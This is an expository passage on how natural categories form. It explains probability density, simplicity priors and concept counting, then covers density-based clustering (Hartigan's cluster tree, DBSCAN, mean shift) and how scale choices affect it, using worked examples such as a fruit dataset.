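# Probability Density and Simplicity in the Formation of Natural Categories

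## The question and the ideas needed to state it

Category formation is the process by which a learner (a person, an animal or a computer program) comes to treat many different things as one kind. Psychologists study it as part of thinking, statisticians as cluster analysis (the sorting of unlabelled data into groups), and computer scientists as machine learning. A *category* is the set of things that the learner treats as one kind, such as lemons, birds or good days for tennis. A *concept* is the learner's way of telling what belongs in the category. Any sizeable collection of things can be divided into categories in an enormous number of ways, but nearly all of them are useless, and no language has a word for a set such as Socrates and the Eiffel Tower.

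One account of what makes the useful categories special appeals to probability density. Some combinations of properties are much more common than others, and a good category surrounds a cluster of common ones. A second account also requires the boundary around the cluster to be simple.

### A bag of fruit

The *Oranges, Lemons and Apples dataset* (2006) records the weight and size of fruit that a speaker bought in March 2006 while preparing a talk on machine learning. The speaker weighed the fruit on kitchen scales and measured each piece by holding it between two compact discs and marking the gap on paper. The copy that jamiebullock posted on GitHub lists 59 pieces of fruit, including 19 oranges and 16 lemons.

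If we plot oranges and lemons by width and height, each fruit is a point. A space like this, with one dimension per measured property, is called a *feature space*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, uses the name "Thingspace" for a feature space with a dimension for every attribute that anything could have. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), a robin is a single point. Other robins lie very near it, sparrows and pigeons a little further away, and penguins and ostriches at the edge of the bird region.

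*Probability density* is probability per unit of length, area or volume in a feature space. Ten of the lemons came from a local shop, and all ten fall inside a rectangle 0.7 cm wide and 1.2 cm tall that contains no oranges. A fruit drawn at random from the 35 has a 10 in 35 chance of landing there, so the average density in the rectangle is about 0.34 per square centimetre. If the 35 fruit were spread evenly over the full range of widths and heights in the data, the density would be about 0.075 everywhere. The rectangle is about four and a half times as dense as that. Other regions are empty. For example, no orange or lemon is between 7.8 and 9 cm wide.

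Suppose someone draws a fruit from the 35 and reports only that it is more than 1.2 times as tall as it is wide. The two hypotheses are lemon and orange. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. All 16 lemons are this elongated, so the likelihood of "lemon" is 1. Only one of the 19 oranges is, so the likelihood of "orange" is 1/19. The *prior* of a hypothesis is its probability before the report, which is 16/35 for lemon and 19/35 for orange. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior by the corresponding likelihood, which gives 16/35 for lemon and 1/35 for orange, or odds of 16 to 1 that the fruit is a lemon.

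Rules can be hypotheses too, but their prior can't come from counting fruit. It can come from *description length*, the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to state a rule, or a rule together with the data it encodes. Listing "orange" or "lemon" for each of the 35 fruit takes 35 bits. We could instead state the rule "a lemon is more than 1.2 times as tall as it is wide" and note the one exception, an orange. If it takes 3 bits to pick which two of the three measurements to compare and in which order, 5 to pick the threshold from 32 possible values, and 6 to identify the exception, the total is 14 bits. A different code would give a different total, but unlike the list, the rule with its exceptions gets longer only when a new fruit breaks the rule.

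A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. In its most common form, each extra bit of description halves the weight, so a longer rule is more probable than a shorter one only if it more than doubles the likelihood for every bit it adds.

### What makes a category usable

A shopper who knows that a fruit is a lemon can expect it to taste sour without cutting it open. In *Explaining Basic Categories*, Corter and Gluck (1992) propose that a category is useful to the extent that it helps people predict the features of its members and communicate those features efficiently.

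They turn the first half of this into a number. Imagine someone guessing whether an object has some feature f, who guesses "yes" as often as the feature occurs. (Corter and Gluck cite evidence that people do guess in roughly this way.) The chance that the object has the feature and that the guesser says so is P(f) × P(f), or P(f)². If the guesser first learns that the object belongs to category c, the chance becomes P(f|c)², where P(f|c) is the frequency of the feature within the category. That news arrives only as often as members of the category turn up, so the average gain, summed over features, is

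CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²].

Corter and Gluck call this quantity *category utility*. In their example, a third of newspapers are tabloids, 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover compared with 60% of all newspapers, and every newspaper uses black ink. The picture contributes 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36), or about 0.15. The ink contributes nothing, although every tabloid uses it, because knowing that a newspaper is a tabloid doesn't make its ink more predictable.

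A useful category must also be learnable from few examples, because someone who has seen only a dozen lemons still needs to predict what the thirteenth will be like. People also need to be able to describe the category to one another. A speaker can state the rule "more than 1.2 times as tall as it is wide" in one sentence, whereas listing the measurements of individual lemons takes much longer.

In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that a system of categories should provide the most information for the least mental effort. She also claimed that attributes in the world, as people perceive it, come in structured combinations rather than arbitrary ones. On this view, categories that closely follow this structure give the most information for the effort.

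### Yudkowsky's two statements

Yudkowsky's *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, published on 23 February 2008, ends with advice on how to "carve reality at its joints", an old phrase for finding the divisions that nature already has. The advice is to "draw your boundaries around concentrations of unusually high probability density in Thingspace."

"Unusually high" here means higher than it would be if the properties were independent. Suppose one property has probability 3/8 and another has probability 1/4. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 3/8 × 1/4, or 6/64. Suppose they actually occur together with probability 8/64. Seeing the second property then raises the probability of the first from 3/8 to 1/2, so one is evidence for the other. The combination is also worth naming. In the most efficient code, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits,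 so naming the two properties separately takes about 3.4 bits, while a single word for the pair takes 3. The single word is shorter exactly when each property raises the probability of the other. A word neither shortens the message nor supports an inference if the combination it names is no more common than chance would make it and nothing else follows from it. Yudkowsky's example is "wiggin", a word coined for people with green eyes and black hair.

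The comparison is with what we would expect from the separate frequencies of the properties, whereas in the fruit example the rectangle was dense compared with an even spread over the whole area.

A day later came *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), in which Yudkowsky reports having left out a qualification on purpose. The amended advice is to "draw simple boundaries around concentrations of unusually high probability density in Thingspace." (The same essay concedes that nobody can measure density without having drawn some boundaries already.)

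The fruit example shows what the extra word prevents. If we draw a tiny circle around each of the sixteen measured lemons and call the inside of the circles "lemon", no orange gets in, not even the misshapen one. But the seventeenth lemon will almost certainly land outside all sixteen circles. This is a *gerrymandered category*, one whose boundary is drawn around particular observed cases and which has no description much shorter than the list of those cases. Yudkowsky argues against such categories on the grounds that nothing larger than a molecule repeats itself exactly. Socrates was shaped much like other people whom hemlock had killed, but not exactly like any of them, so a category made of their exact shapes would not have predicted that hemlock would kill him.

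Yudkowsky ties this to an old distinction in the philosophy of language. The *extension* of a word is the collection of things it applies to, and its *intension* is the rule for applying it. According to Yudkowsky, words need intensions because a learner with only a list of past cases has no way to handle a new one.

### Counting concepts

The case for adding simplicity rests largely on the number of possible concepts. In learning theory, a concept is a rule that includes or excludes each possible case. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* counts the possible rules for "good days on which to play tennis". It adapts the example from Tom Mitchell's chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997), in a well-known textbook.

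A day has four attributes. The sky is sunny, cloudy or rainy; the air is warm or cold; the humidity is normal or high; the wind is strong or weak. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days.

Suppose the learner may use only concepts that, for each attribute, either require one value or accept any value. One such concept is "warm air and high humidity, with any sky and any wind". The sky has four options (three values and "any") and each other attribute has three, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 concepts. Adding the concept "no day is good" brings the total to 109.

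Now the learner sees three days. Two were sunny, warm and humid, one with strong wind and one with weak wind, and both were good for tennis. The other was rainy, cold and humid with strong wind, and was not. Only 6 of the 109 concepts fit all three days. The narrowest is "sunny, warm and humid", and the two broadest are "warm" and "sunny". The six classify many days differently, but none of them includes a day that is both cold and not sunny. There are eight such days, and the learner has seen only one, so it can already classify the other seven as not good for tennis.

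The learner cannot represent "sunny or warm" in this format, although that concept also fits the three days. Mitchell gives a more serious case, in which a sunny day and a cloudy day are good, an otherwise identical rainy day is bad, and no concept in the format fits all three.

Without the restriction, any set of days is a concept, and 24 days have 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 sets. After the same three examples, 2²¹ of these concepts, or 2,097,152, still fit. For each one that includes a given unseen day, another excludes that day but is otherwise identical, so both fit the evidence equally well. The remaining concepts therefore split evenly on every unseen day. This is still true after 23 days, when two concepts remain and disagree about the twenty-fourth. So the examples give the learner no basis for predicting an unseen day, and the learner can identify the right concept only by seeing all 24.

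Mitchell concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions about the concept has no rational basis for classifying anything it has not seen. Such a learner lacks an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Mitchell formally defines this bias as the smallest set of assumptions that, added to the data, would make the learner's classifications follow by deduction. If the learner with the restricted format answers only when all the surviving concepts agree, its bias is the assumption that the true concept is one of the 109.

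As properties are added, the number of possible concepts grows much faster than the number of possible descriptions. LessWrong's *Superexponential Conceptspace* gives the general formula. With *n* yes-or-no properties, there are 2ⁿ possible descriptions, and since a concept may include or exclude each description, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible concepts. Three properties give 8 descriptions and 256 concepts, while five give 32 descriptions and more than four billion concepts.

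| Task | Possible cases | Concepts in the restricted format | All concepts | Examples needed, restricted | Examples needed, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis, four attributes | 24 | 109 | 2²⁴ | 7 | 24 |
| Tennis, with water temperature added | 48 | 325 | 2⁴⁸ | 9 | 48 |
| Mitchell's original, six attributes | 96 | 973 | 2⁹⁶ | 10 | 96 |
| Forty yes-or-no attributes | 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2^(2⁴⁰) | 64 | 2⁴⁰ |

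The figures for the restricted format assume that each example rules out about half of the remaining concepts. Mitchell points out that such an example does not always exist, so learners may need more examples than this. Even so, the number of halvings grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, while each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of examples the unrestricted learner needs.

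The count shows that a learner needs some inductive bias, but it does not by itself show that the bias must favor simplicity. Restricting the learner to any 109 of the 16,777,216 concepts, even 109 chosen at random, would narrow the options as much. Mitchell distinguishes biases that exclude some concepts entirely from biases that only rank them. A simplicity prior can be the second kind, so a learner can still adopt "sunny or warm" if the evidence supports it.

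### Three separate questions

Arguments about natural categories often mix three questions. The first, about the world, is whether the things in a domain form clusters, and in which features. The second, about good reasoning, is how a learner with limited time and memory should group things in such a world. The third, about behaviour, is how people or neural networks actually group them.

MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, keep the three apart using a method called rational analysis. They first assume that the categories in the environment nest inside one another, as species nest inside families. Then they give the learner an aim adapted from Corter and Gluck, which is to form categories that carry as much information as possible about the features of things. They build a program that pursues this aim with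 limited computation, and only then compare its answers with those people gave in published experiments. In an earlier rational analysis, the psychologist John Anderson instead assumed a flat set of separate categories and aimed for the smallest error in predicting features. When a program of this kind fails to match people, the fault may lie in the assumption about the environment, the aim or the assumed limits on computation, and the mismatch alone is not enough to tell which.

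Yudkowsky's two statements answer the question about good reasoning, though both assume that the world has dense regions to find. Evidence about behaviour bears on them only indirectly. If a child sorts the bag of fruit by colour, the clusters in width and height are still there, and colour may have suited the child's purpose better.

The answers matter for AI because people can more easily understand and direct an AI system that divides the world roughly as they do. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth describes the hopeful possibility that a wide range of minds, including artificial ones, converge on roughly the same abstract concepts.

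## Grouping things by density alone

In his first statement, Yudkowsky says a learner should draw boundaries around concentrations of high density, but he does not define a concentration. The statistician John Hartigan had published an exact definition in 1975. His definition is the strongest form of the density answer because it makes "these things form a natural group" a claim about the world that data can support or count against. It assumes the features and their scales have already been chosen, although changing the scales can alter which regions are dense.

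### Clusters at every level

For a given density level λ, the part of the feature space where the density is at least λ may consist of several separate pieces. Two points belong to the same piece if they are joined by a path along which the density never drops below λ. Each piece is a *density cluster* at level λ. If the density were the height of a landscape and water filled it up to height λ, the clusters would be the islands.

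Suppose a property ranges from 0 to 1, with a density of 1.6 on each outer quarter of the range and 0.4 on the middle half. The total probability is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1. At levels above 0.4 and up to 1.6, only the outer quarters remain, and they form two clusters. At 0.4 or below, the middle half also remains and joins them into one cluster.

Lowering the level can make clusters grow or merge, but it can't split them. So any two density clusters, whatever their levels, are either nested or entirely separate. Together, the clusters at all levels form the *cluster tree*. In the example, the trunk is the whole range, and it divides into two branches just above 0.4. The *merge height* of two points is the highest level at which they share a cluster. It is 1.6 for the points 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.4 for 0.1 and 0.9.

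Hartigan gave little argument for this definition beyond remarking that each cluster is a dense region surrounded by a less dense one. Arias-Castro and Coda (2024), in *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering*, supply an argument. They begin with densities made of flat pieces, as in the example, and lay down three conditions:

- A cluster must be in one piece.
- A cluster must not cut through a region of constant density.
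- Every part of a cluster must be denser than any region that borders the cluster.

In the example, the second condition leaves only combinations of the left quarter, the middle half and the right quarter. The first excludes the two outer quarters together without the middle. The third excludes the middle half, alone or with one of its neighbours, because it would border something denser. This leaves the left quarter, the right quarter and the whole range, which form Hartigan's tree. Arias-Castro and Coda prove that every density of this kind has exactly one most detailed tree that meets the conditions. They then extend the construction to continuous densities and, under mild assumptions, again get Hartigan's tree.

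Someone who rejects one of the conditions can reject the conclusion. The popular *k-means* method violates these conditions. It places a chosen number of centres to minimize the total squared distance from things to their nearest centre, then groups things by nearest centre. With two centres, it would cut the example at 0.5, through the middle of a flat region. That may be the right cut for dividing a delivery area between two depots, but it's hard to defend as an account of which groups exist in the world.

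### Finding the clusters in a sample

A learner doesn't see the density. It sees a sample, and has to estimate where the dense regions are. The best-known method is DBSCAN, which Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996) introduced in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*. The user supplies a distance measure, a radius and a minimum number of points. Schubert, Sander and colleagues (2017), in *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited*, reduce the method to a few steps:

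1. For every point, find all the points within the radius, including the point itself. If there are at least the minimum number, call it a *core point*.
2. Join core points that lie within the radius of each other. Each chain of joined core points starts a cluster.
3. Add every other point to the cluster of a core point within the radius, if there is one. These are *border points*.
4. Leave out whatever remains as noise.

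Take the points 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12 and 20, with a minimum of three.

| Point | Points within 1.5 | Role | Points within 6 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | border | 1, 2, 3, 4 | core |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | core | 1, 2, 3, 4 | core |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | core | 1, 2, 3, 4 | core |
| 4 | 3, 4 | border | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | core |
| 10 | 10, 11 | border | 4, 10, 11, 12 | core |
| 11 | 10, 11, 12 | core | 10, 11, 12 | core |
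| 12 | 11, 12 | border | 10, 11, 12 | core |
| 20 | 20 | noise | 20 | noise |

With radius 1.5, the core points 2 and 3 form one cluster with 1 and 4, the core point 11 forms another with 10 and 12, and 20 is an outlier. With radius 6, the points 4 and 10 are both core points and lie exactly 6 apart, which counts as within the radius, so the two groups merge into a single cluster of seven. The point 20 is still an outlier.

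The two results correspond to cuts at two density levels. Dividing the share of the sample within the radius by the length of the interval searched gives a simple estimate of the density at a point. With radius 1.5, a core point needs at least three of the eight points in an interval of length 3, which is a density of 0.125. With radius 6, the required density falls to about 0.03. The wider window also smooths the estimate, which raises the estimated density in the empty stretch between 4 and 10. *DBSCAN* (Wang, Lu and Rinaldo, 2017) shows that a slightly simplified version of the algorithm finds exactly the clusters of this density estimate when each point that reaches the level is expanded into a ball. *Fully Adaptive Density-Based Clustering* (Steinwart, 2015) notes that statisticians have no generally accepted rule for choosing the level.

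DBSCAN works without labelled examples or a preset number of groups, and its clusters needn't have any particular shape. Ester and colleagues wanted to find groups such as houses along a river. If the river winds, the houses form a long, bent cluster, which DBSCAN can find by linking neighbouring houses. In k-means, every group is the set of things nearest to one centre, and such a set can't bend around another group. DBSCAN can also leave a point unclassified, as it does with the point 20, whereas k-means puts every point in a group. A learner who grouped things as DBSCAN does could see one very strange fruit without calling it a lemon or inventing a new kind for it.

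A single density level may not suit every cluster. *An Asymptotic Equivalence between the Mean-Shift Algorithm and the Cluster Tree* (Arias-Castro and Qiao, 2021) plots a density with peaks of about 0.28 and 0.40 and a valley between them at about 0.03. A level below the valley gives one cluster, and a level between the valley and the lower peak gives two. A level between the heights of the two peaks gives one again, because it excludes the lower peak. The cluster tree keeps both peaks because it records the clusters at every level.

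### Climbing to a peak

The tree does not determine which group the things in the valley belong to, but another method from 1975, by Keinosuke Fukunaga and Larry Hostetler, does. From each point, the method moves uphill in the direction where density rises fastest until it reaches a peak, or *mode*. Points that reach the same mode belong to the same group.

*Mean shift* does this with a sample. It replaces a position with the average of the sample points within some radius of it, and repeats until the position stops moving. The average moves toward the denser side because more of the neighbours lie there. With the eight points above and a radius of 2.5, a search that starts at 1 moves to 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. It then moves to 2.5, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and stays there. Searches from 2, 3 and 4 also end at 2.5, and those from 10, 11 and 12 end at 11. The point 20 has no neighbours,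 so its search stays at 20. Unlike DBSCAN, mean shift treats an outlier like this as its own peak, which makes it a group of one.

With a narrower radius of 1.5, searches from 1 and 2 end at 2 and those from 3 and 4 end at 3, so the method divides four evenly spaced points into two pairs. Evenly spread points have no peak, so the grouping depends on arbitrary details of the window. The 1.6/0.4 density is even harder for mode-seeking because it is flat except at the two jumps, and a point in a flat region has no uphill direction. Hartigan's definition handles this density without difficulty.

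The two approaches agree on smooth densities. Arias-Castro and Qiao use the cluster tree to divide the whole space. Their method starts at any point, raises the level slightly, moves to the nearest place in the current cluster where the density equals the new level, and repeats. They prove that this route becomes the path of steepest ascent as the steps shrink, so from almost every starting point both lead to the same mode. The proof assumes that the density falls to zero far away, that its slope changes smoothly, and that it has no flat tops or similar degenerate spots. Under these assumptions, defining categories as dense regions produces the same groups as defining them as the surroundings of a most typical case.

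### What a large enough sample can recover

The cluster tree is a property of the population, so a tree estimated from a sample can be right or wrong. Hartigan proposed a test for this in 1981. For any two separate density clusters A and B, the test compares the smallest cluster in the estimated tree that contains every sampled point from A with the smallest that contains every sampled point from B. An estimation method is *Hartigan consistent* if the probability that these two clusters are separate approaches 1 as the sample grows, whichever A and B we choose.

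*Single linkage*, one of the simplest methods, joins any two points closer than some distance and builds a tree by increasing that distance. Hartigan showed that it is consistent with one feature but not with two or more. By the time the distance is large enough to include the last outlying point of A, a chain of stray points may well have connected A to B.

In *Consistent procedures for cluster tree estimation and pruning*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014) use a remedy that resembles DBSCAN. They admit a point only once it has enough neighbours within the current distance, so stray points can't form bridges early on. They prove that the method is Hartigan consistent and give guarantees for finite samples. Roughly, the method can separate two clusters if a strip of some minimum width lies between them and the density in the strip is lower by some minimum fraction. It needs more points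 when the strip is narrower or the drop in density is smaller.

Eldridge, Belkin and Wang (2015), in *Beyond Hartigan Consistency*, construct trees that pass Hartigan's test but split a true cluster into false ones or nest points in the wrong order. The test requires a tree to separate distinct clusters but hardly constrains the level at which it joins the points within a single cluster. Eldridge and colleagues therefore compare merge heights, the levels at which pairs of points join, in the estimated and true trees. A tree's error is the largest difference over all pairs. In the 1.6/0.4 example, a tree that joined 0.1 and 0.9 at level 0.7 would have an error of at least 0.3. The method that Chaudhuri and colleagues analyse also passes this stricter test.

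Under the stricter measure, an accurate density estimate gives an accurate clustering. If the estimated density is within some margin of the true density everywhere, every merge height is within the same margin of its true value. For example, an estimate of the example density that is off by less than 0.6 everywhere still shows two clusters at level 1, because it stays above 1 on the outer quarters and below 1 in the middle.

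Finding the clusters of an estimated density can still be slow, because it means tracing the outlines of regions in a space with many dimensions. Hashemian (2026), in *Topological Equivalence of Spectral and Density Cluster Hierarchies*, studies an alternative that measures distance using a random walk that hops between nearby places and favours dense ones. Two starting points count as close if, after a certain number of steps, walks from them are likely to be in much the same places. Hashemian proves that single linkage with this kind of distance gives a tree of the same shape as the density cluster tree, provided that the walk spreads throughout each cluster well before it is likely to cross a valley and leave. Under that condition, the method can recover Hartigan's clusters without estimating the density everywhere.

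### The cost of dimension

Consistency promises success only in the limit. Wang and colleagues work out how fast the error shrinks, where the error is the depth of the shallowest valley that the learner can reliably detect. For a density in d dimensions whose slope changes smoothly, they find that with n points the error is of the order of

n^(−2/(4+d)),

ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method can do better on every such density. The rate is the same as for estimating the density itself, so in this setting a learner who wants only the clusters saves nothing.

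To reach an error of 0.1, the learner needs n = 10^((4+d)/2) points, which is about 300 for one feature, 10⁷ for ten features and 10⁵² for a hundred. The constants could change these figures a good deal, but they don't affect how the requirement grows as the error shrinks for a given number of features. Halving the error takes about six times as many points with one feature, 128 times with ten, and more than 10¹⁵ times with a hundred.

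This is an instance of the *curse of dimensionality*. Density is local, and a learner has almost no local data in a space with many dimensions. Suppose things are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and a learner wants a smaller cube that contains 1% of them. The smaller cube's sides have length 0.01 in one dimension, 0.63 in ten and 0.95 in a hundred, where it covers almost the full range of every feature.

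The lower bound describes the hardest densities, and clusters with wide, empty gaps between them are easier to find. Sharp edges also help, but even when the density jumps at the edge of a cluster, as in the 1.6/0.4 example, Wang and colleagues find that halving the distance between clusters multiplies the necessary sample by about 2^d. That factor is 2 in one dimension and 1,024 in ten.

Defenders of density can reasonably reply that the number of measured features may greatly exceed the number of ways in which the things vary. Photographs of one face may have a hundred thousand pixels each, but if only the direction of the lamp changes, two numbers are enough to specify each picture. The pictures then lie on a curved two-dimensional surface inside the pixel space. Mathematicians call such a surface, whatever its dimension, a *manifold*, and its dimension is the *intrinsic dimension* of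 the data.

*Cluster Trees on Manifolds* (Balakrishnan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2013) proves that, for data on a manifold, the sample size needed by a method much like that of Chaudhuri and colleagues depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than on the number of features. The learner doesn't have to find the manifold first. The theorem assumes that the manifold is smooth, doesn't bend too sharply and doesn't come too close to touching itself. The required sample size rises steeply as the permitted bending increases. The paper extends the result to data scattered around a manifold, but only for certain kinds of noise.

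Whether real data are like this has to be measured. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the dimension of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, doubling the radius around a point takes in about 2^d times as many neighbours, so these distances can be used to estimate d. The estimates for ImageNet were between 26 and 43 dimensions, compared with 150,528 pixel values per image. To check the method, Pope and colleagues applied it to images from a generator with only ten of its inputs free to vary, and the estimate was near ten.

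Even if we accept the low figures, the formula implies that we need 10¹⁵ images at 26 dimensions and about 3 × 10²³ at 43. ImageNet's standard training set has a little over a million images.

The low figures are also in doubt. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images* puts MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at 7 to 13 dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later work finding such estimates severely too low. A newer method gives 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Some data may not lie on a manifold at all. According to *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025), the vectors that language models use to represent pieces of words fail tests of whether they form a manifold, which makes any single figure for their dimension unreliable. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, adds that recovering the true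 dimension requires assumptions about the shape of the data at every scale, which a finite, noisy sample can't establish.

There is better evidence that low dimension helps where it exists. Pope and colleagues trained image classifiers on generated pictures of two dog breeds. The classifiers needed more examples when the generator had more free inputs, but enlarging the pictures made little difference. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) describes a similar result for image generators, which learned consistently better from pictures generated from 10 free inputs than from pictures generated from 100. In both experiments, the researchers built the low dimension into the data.

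A neural network can separate two labelled categories by finding a boundary between them, without estimating the density of either. That boundary can be simple even where the density on each side is complicated. Networks often learn to recognise a kind of object from a few hundred or a few thousand labelled photographs. Pope and colleagues take this as a sign that images have very few intrinsic dimensions, but a simple boundary could also explain it.

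## Choosing the features and scales in which density is measured

A learner who groups things by density starts with a list of features and a scale for each, neither of which comes from the density itself. Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so changing a feature's scale changes the densities even though the things themselves stay the same.

### Densities change with the scale

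Suppose the sides of some wooden cubes are spread evenly between 1 and 3 cm. The density is then 0.5 per centimetre at every side length. We could equally well describe the cubes by volume, which runs from 1 to 27 cm³. An extra millimetre of side adds roughly nine times as much volume to the largest cubes as to the smallest. On the volume scale, the small cubes are therefore closer together than the large ones, and the density is nine times as high at the small end as at the large end.

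The general rule is the *change-of-variables formula*. Let a new measurement z be an increasing function f of the old measurement x. Near x, the function stretches lengths by its slope f′(x), while the probability in each small interval stays the same. The density therefore falls by that factor:

p_new(z) = p_old(x) / f′(x), where z = f(x).

With several features, we divide by the factor by which the function multiplies a small volume around the point.

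Converting centimetres to millimetres has slope 10 everywhere, so every density falls to a tenth of its old value and the cluster tree keeps its shape. Uneven stretching, where the slope varies, can change the tree completely. The 1.6/0.4 density from the previous section can serve as an example.

| Scale | Each outer part | Middle part | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | length 0.25, density 1.6 | length 0.5, density 0.4 | two, at the ends |
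| Cumulative probability | length 0.4, density 1 | length 0.2, density 1 | none |
| Outer parts × 1.8, middle × 0.2 | length 0.45, density 0.89 | length 0.1, density 2.0 | one, in the middle |

The *cumulative probability* of a value is the share of things with a lower value, which is what a percentile measures. Its slope is the density, so the formula divides each density by itself and gives 1 everywhere, which leaves the tree with a trunk and no branches. The other change keeps the total length at 1 and all the things in order, but it turns the valley into the only peak.

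A continuous, invertible function can narrow a completely empty gap between groups but can't close it, so the groups stay separate. However, nobody can tell from a sample alone whether a gap is empty or things in it are just very rare.

### Whether a good method should ignore the scale

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, apply the formula to anomaly detection, in which a program flags cases unlike those it has learned from. A common method estimates the density of ordinary cases and flags anything below some level, so the cases it treats as ordinary are those in Hartigan's clusters at that level. This method has failed in surprising ways. For example, models that had learned the density of photographs of animals and vehicles did not flag photographs of house numbers. Other researchers blamed poor density estimates or the curse of dimensionality,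 but Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect estimate.

They start from the idea that whether something is an anomaly depends on the thing and not on how we record it. An invertible change of representation keeps all the information, so it shouldn't turn an ordinary case into an anomaly. Learning from labelled examples meets this standard, at least with unlimited data, because the right rule exists in every such representation. Density does not meet it. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, if the density is positive everywhere, we can assign almost any positive scores to the points and then find a continuous, invertible change that makes each point's density equal its score. The change affects only one feature, which we stretch at each point by the old density divided by the desired one. (The factors 1.8 and 0.2 in the table follow this recipe.)

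Requiring the data to have a familiar overall shape, such as a bell curve in every direction, doesn't determine which points have high density. With two or more features, Le Lan and Dinh can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. They spread the data evenly over a cube, twist a round region inside it so that the two points trade places while the region's edge stays still, and then undo the spreading.

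Density can also mislead in ordinary representations. Le Lan and Dinh generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black. About one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but the blacks occupy a thousand times as much of the colour space as the whites. The two therefore have the same density, and a density threshold flags only the grey pixels.

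Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected the paper in 2020, mainly because they disagreed that results should stay the same under every invertible change of the features. A commentary by appliedAI TransferLab explains why this requirement is too strong. Imagine particles whose states range evenly from 0 to 1, except in one short interval where they are half as common. The scientists studying them can't measure states directly and can only compare particles, so for each one they record the share of others with a lower state. That share is the cumulative probability, and its distribution is uniform wherever the sparse interval lies, so no method could find the interval from these records. A fully invariant method must give the same result for the true states as for the records, so it couldn't find the interval even from the true states. With one feature, such a method amounts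 to a list of percentiles chosen before seeing any data.

The same reasoning applies to categories. A fully invariant method could split the 1.6/0.4 density into two groups only if it also split uniform data at the same percentiles. Anyone who says that dense regions are natural categories is therefore claiming that some scales are better than others, and needs a reason for preferring them.

Comparing two densities removes part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the ratio of a density to some background density doesn't depend on the scale, although someone must then choose the background. Yudkowsky makes this kind of comparison in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* when he calls a density "unusually high", and his background is the density we would expect if the properties were independent. If we stretch the height scale unevenly, the actual and expected densities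 change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

The ratio can still change if we combine features into new ones. For example, if width and height are independent but height varies more, their sum and their difference are correlated. With a single feature, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so we can't use it to find the two groups in the 1.6/0.4 density.

### Standardising the features

A learner with several features must also decide how much a difference in one feature counts relative to a difference in another. Suppose fruit A is 6 cm wide and weighs 100 g, B is 9 cm wide and weighs 101 g, and C is 6.1 cm wide and weighs 110 g. In centimetres and grams, A is 3.2 units from B and 10 from C. If we give the weights in kilograms, A is 3 units from B and only 0.1 from C. The cluster tree of the true density stays the same under this change of units, because the change rescales each feature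 evenly. But DBSCAN, mean shift and k-means all use distances to group sample points, so their groups can change.

The usual solution is to *standardise* each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean. Every feature then has a standard deviation of 1, whatever its original units.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is a convention, and it makes distances depend on which things happen to be in the sample. Among the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, the gap between 4 and 10 is 1.39 standard deviations. Adding the number 20 shrinks the gap to 0.98, so it counts for less against differences in other features. Dividing by the range, another common convention, has the same problem. The same addition then shrinks the gap from 0.55 to 0.32.

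Standardising can also obscure the feature that separates two groups. Suppose half the things lie close to 0 on one feature and the other half close to 10, while a second feature is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the groups is ten times the standard deviation of the noise. But the gap gives the first feature a standard deviation of about 5, so standardising shrinks it to about twice the standard deviation of the noise.

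Standardising gives every listed feature equal weight, so the result depends on which features are listed. Mass, volume and density count as three features, although any two determine the third. Yudkowsky's Thingspace includes all three, and *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* concedes that Thingspace may be "too poorly defined" to have a size.

### Why the data can't choose the features

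Equal weighting fails if the list includes every possible property, because any two different things then share the same number of properties. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969, in a result known as the *ugly duckling theorem*. Suppose there are two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, and every set of these birds counts as a property that its members share. The eight sets are the empty set, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}. The two swans share two properties, {A, B} and {A, B, D}. Swan A and the duckling also share two, {A, D} and {A, B, D}, so by this count the duckling resembles swan A as much as swan B does. With *n* things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties and differ on half of the total.

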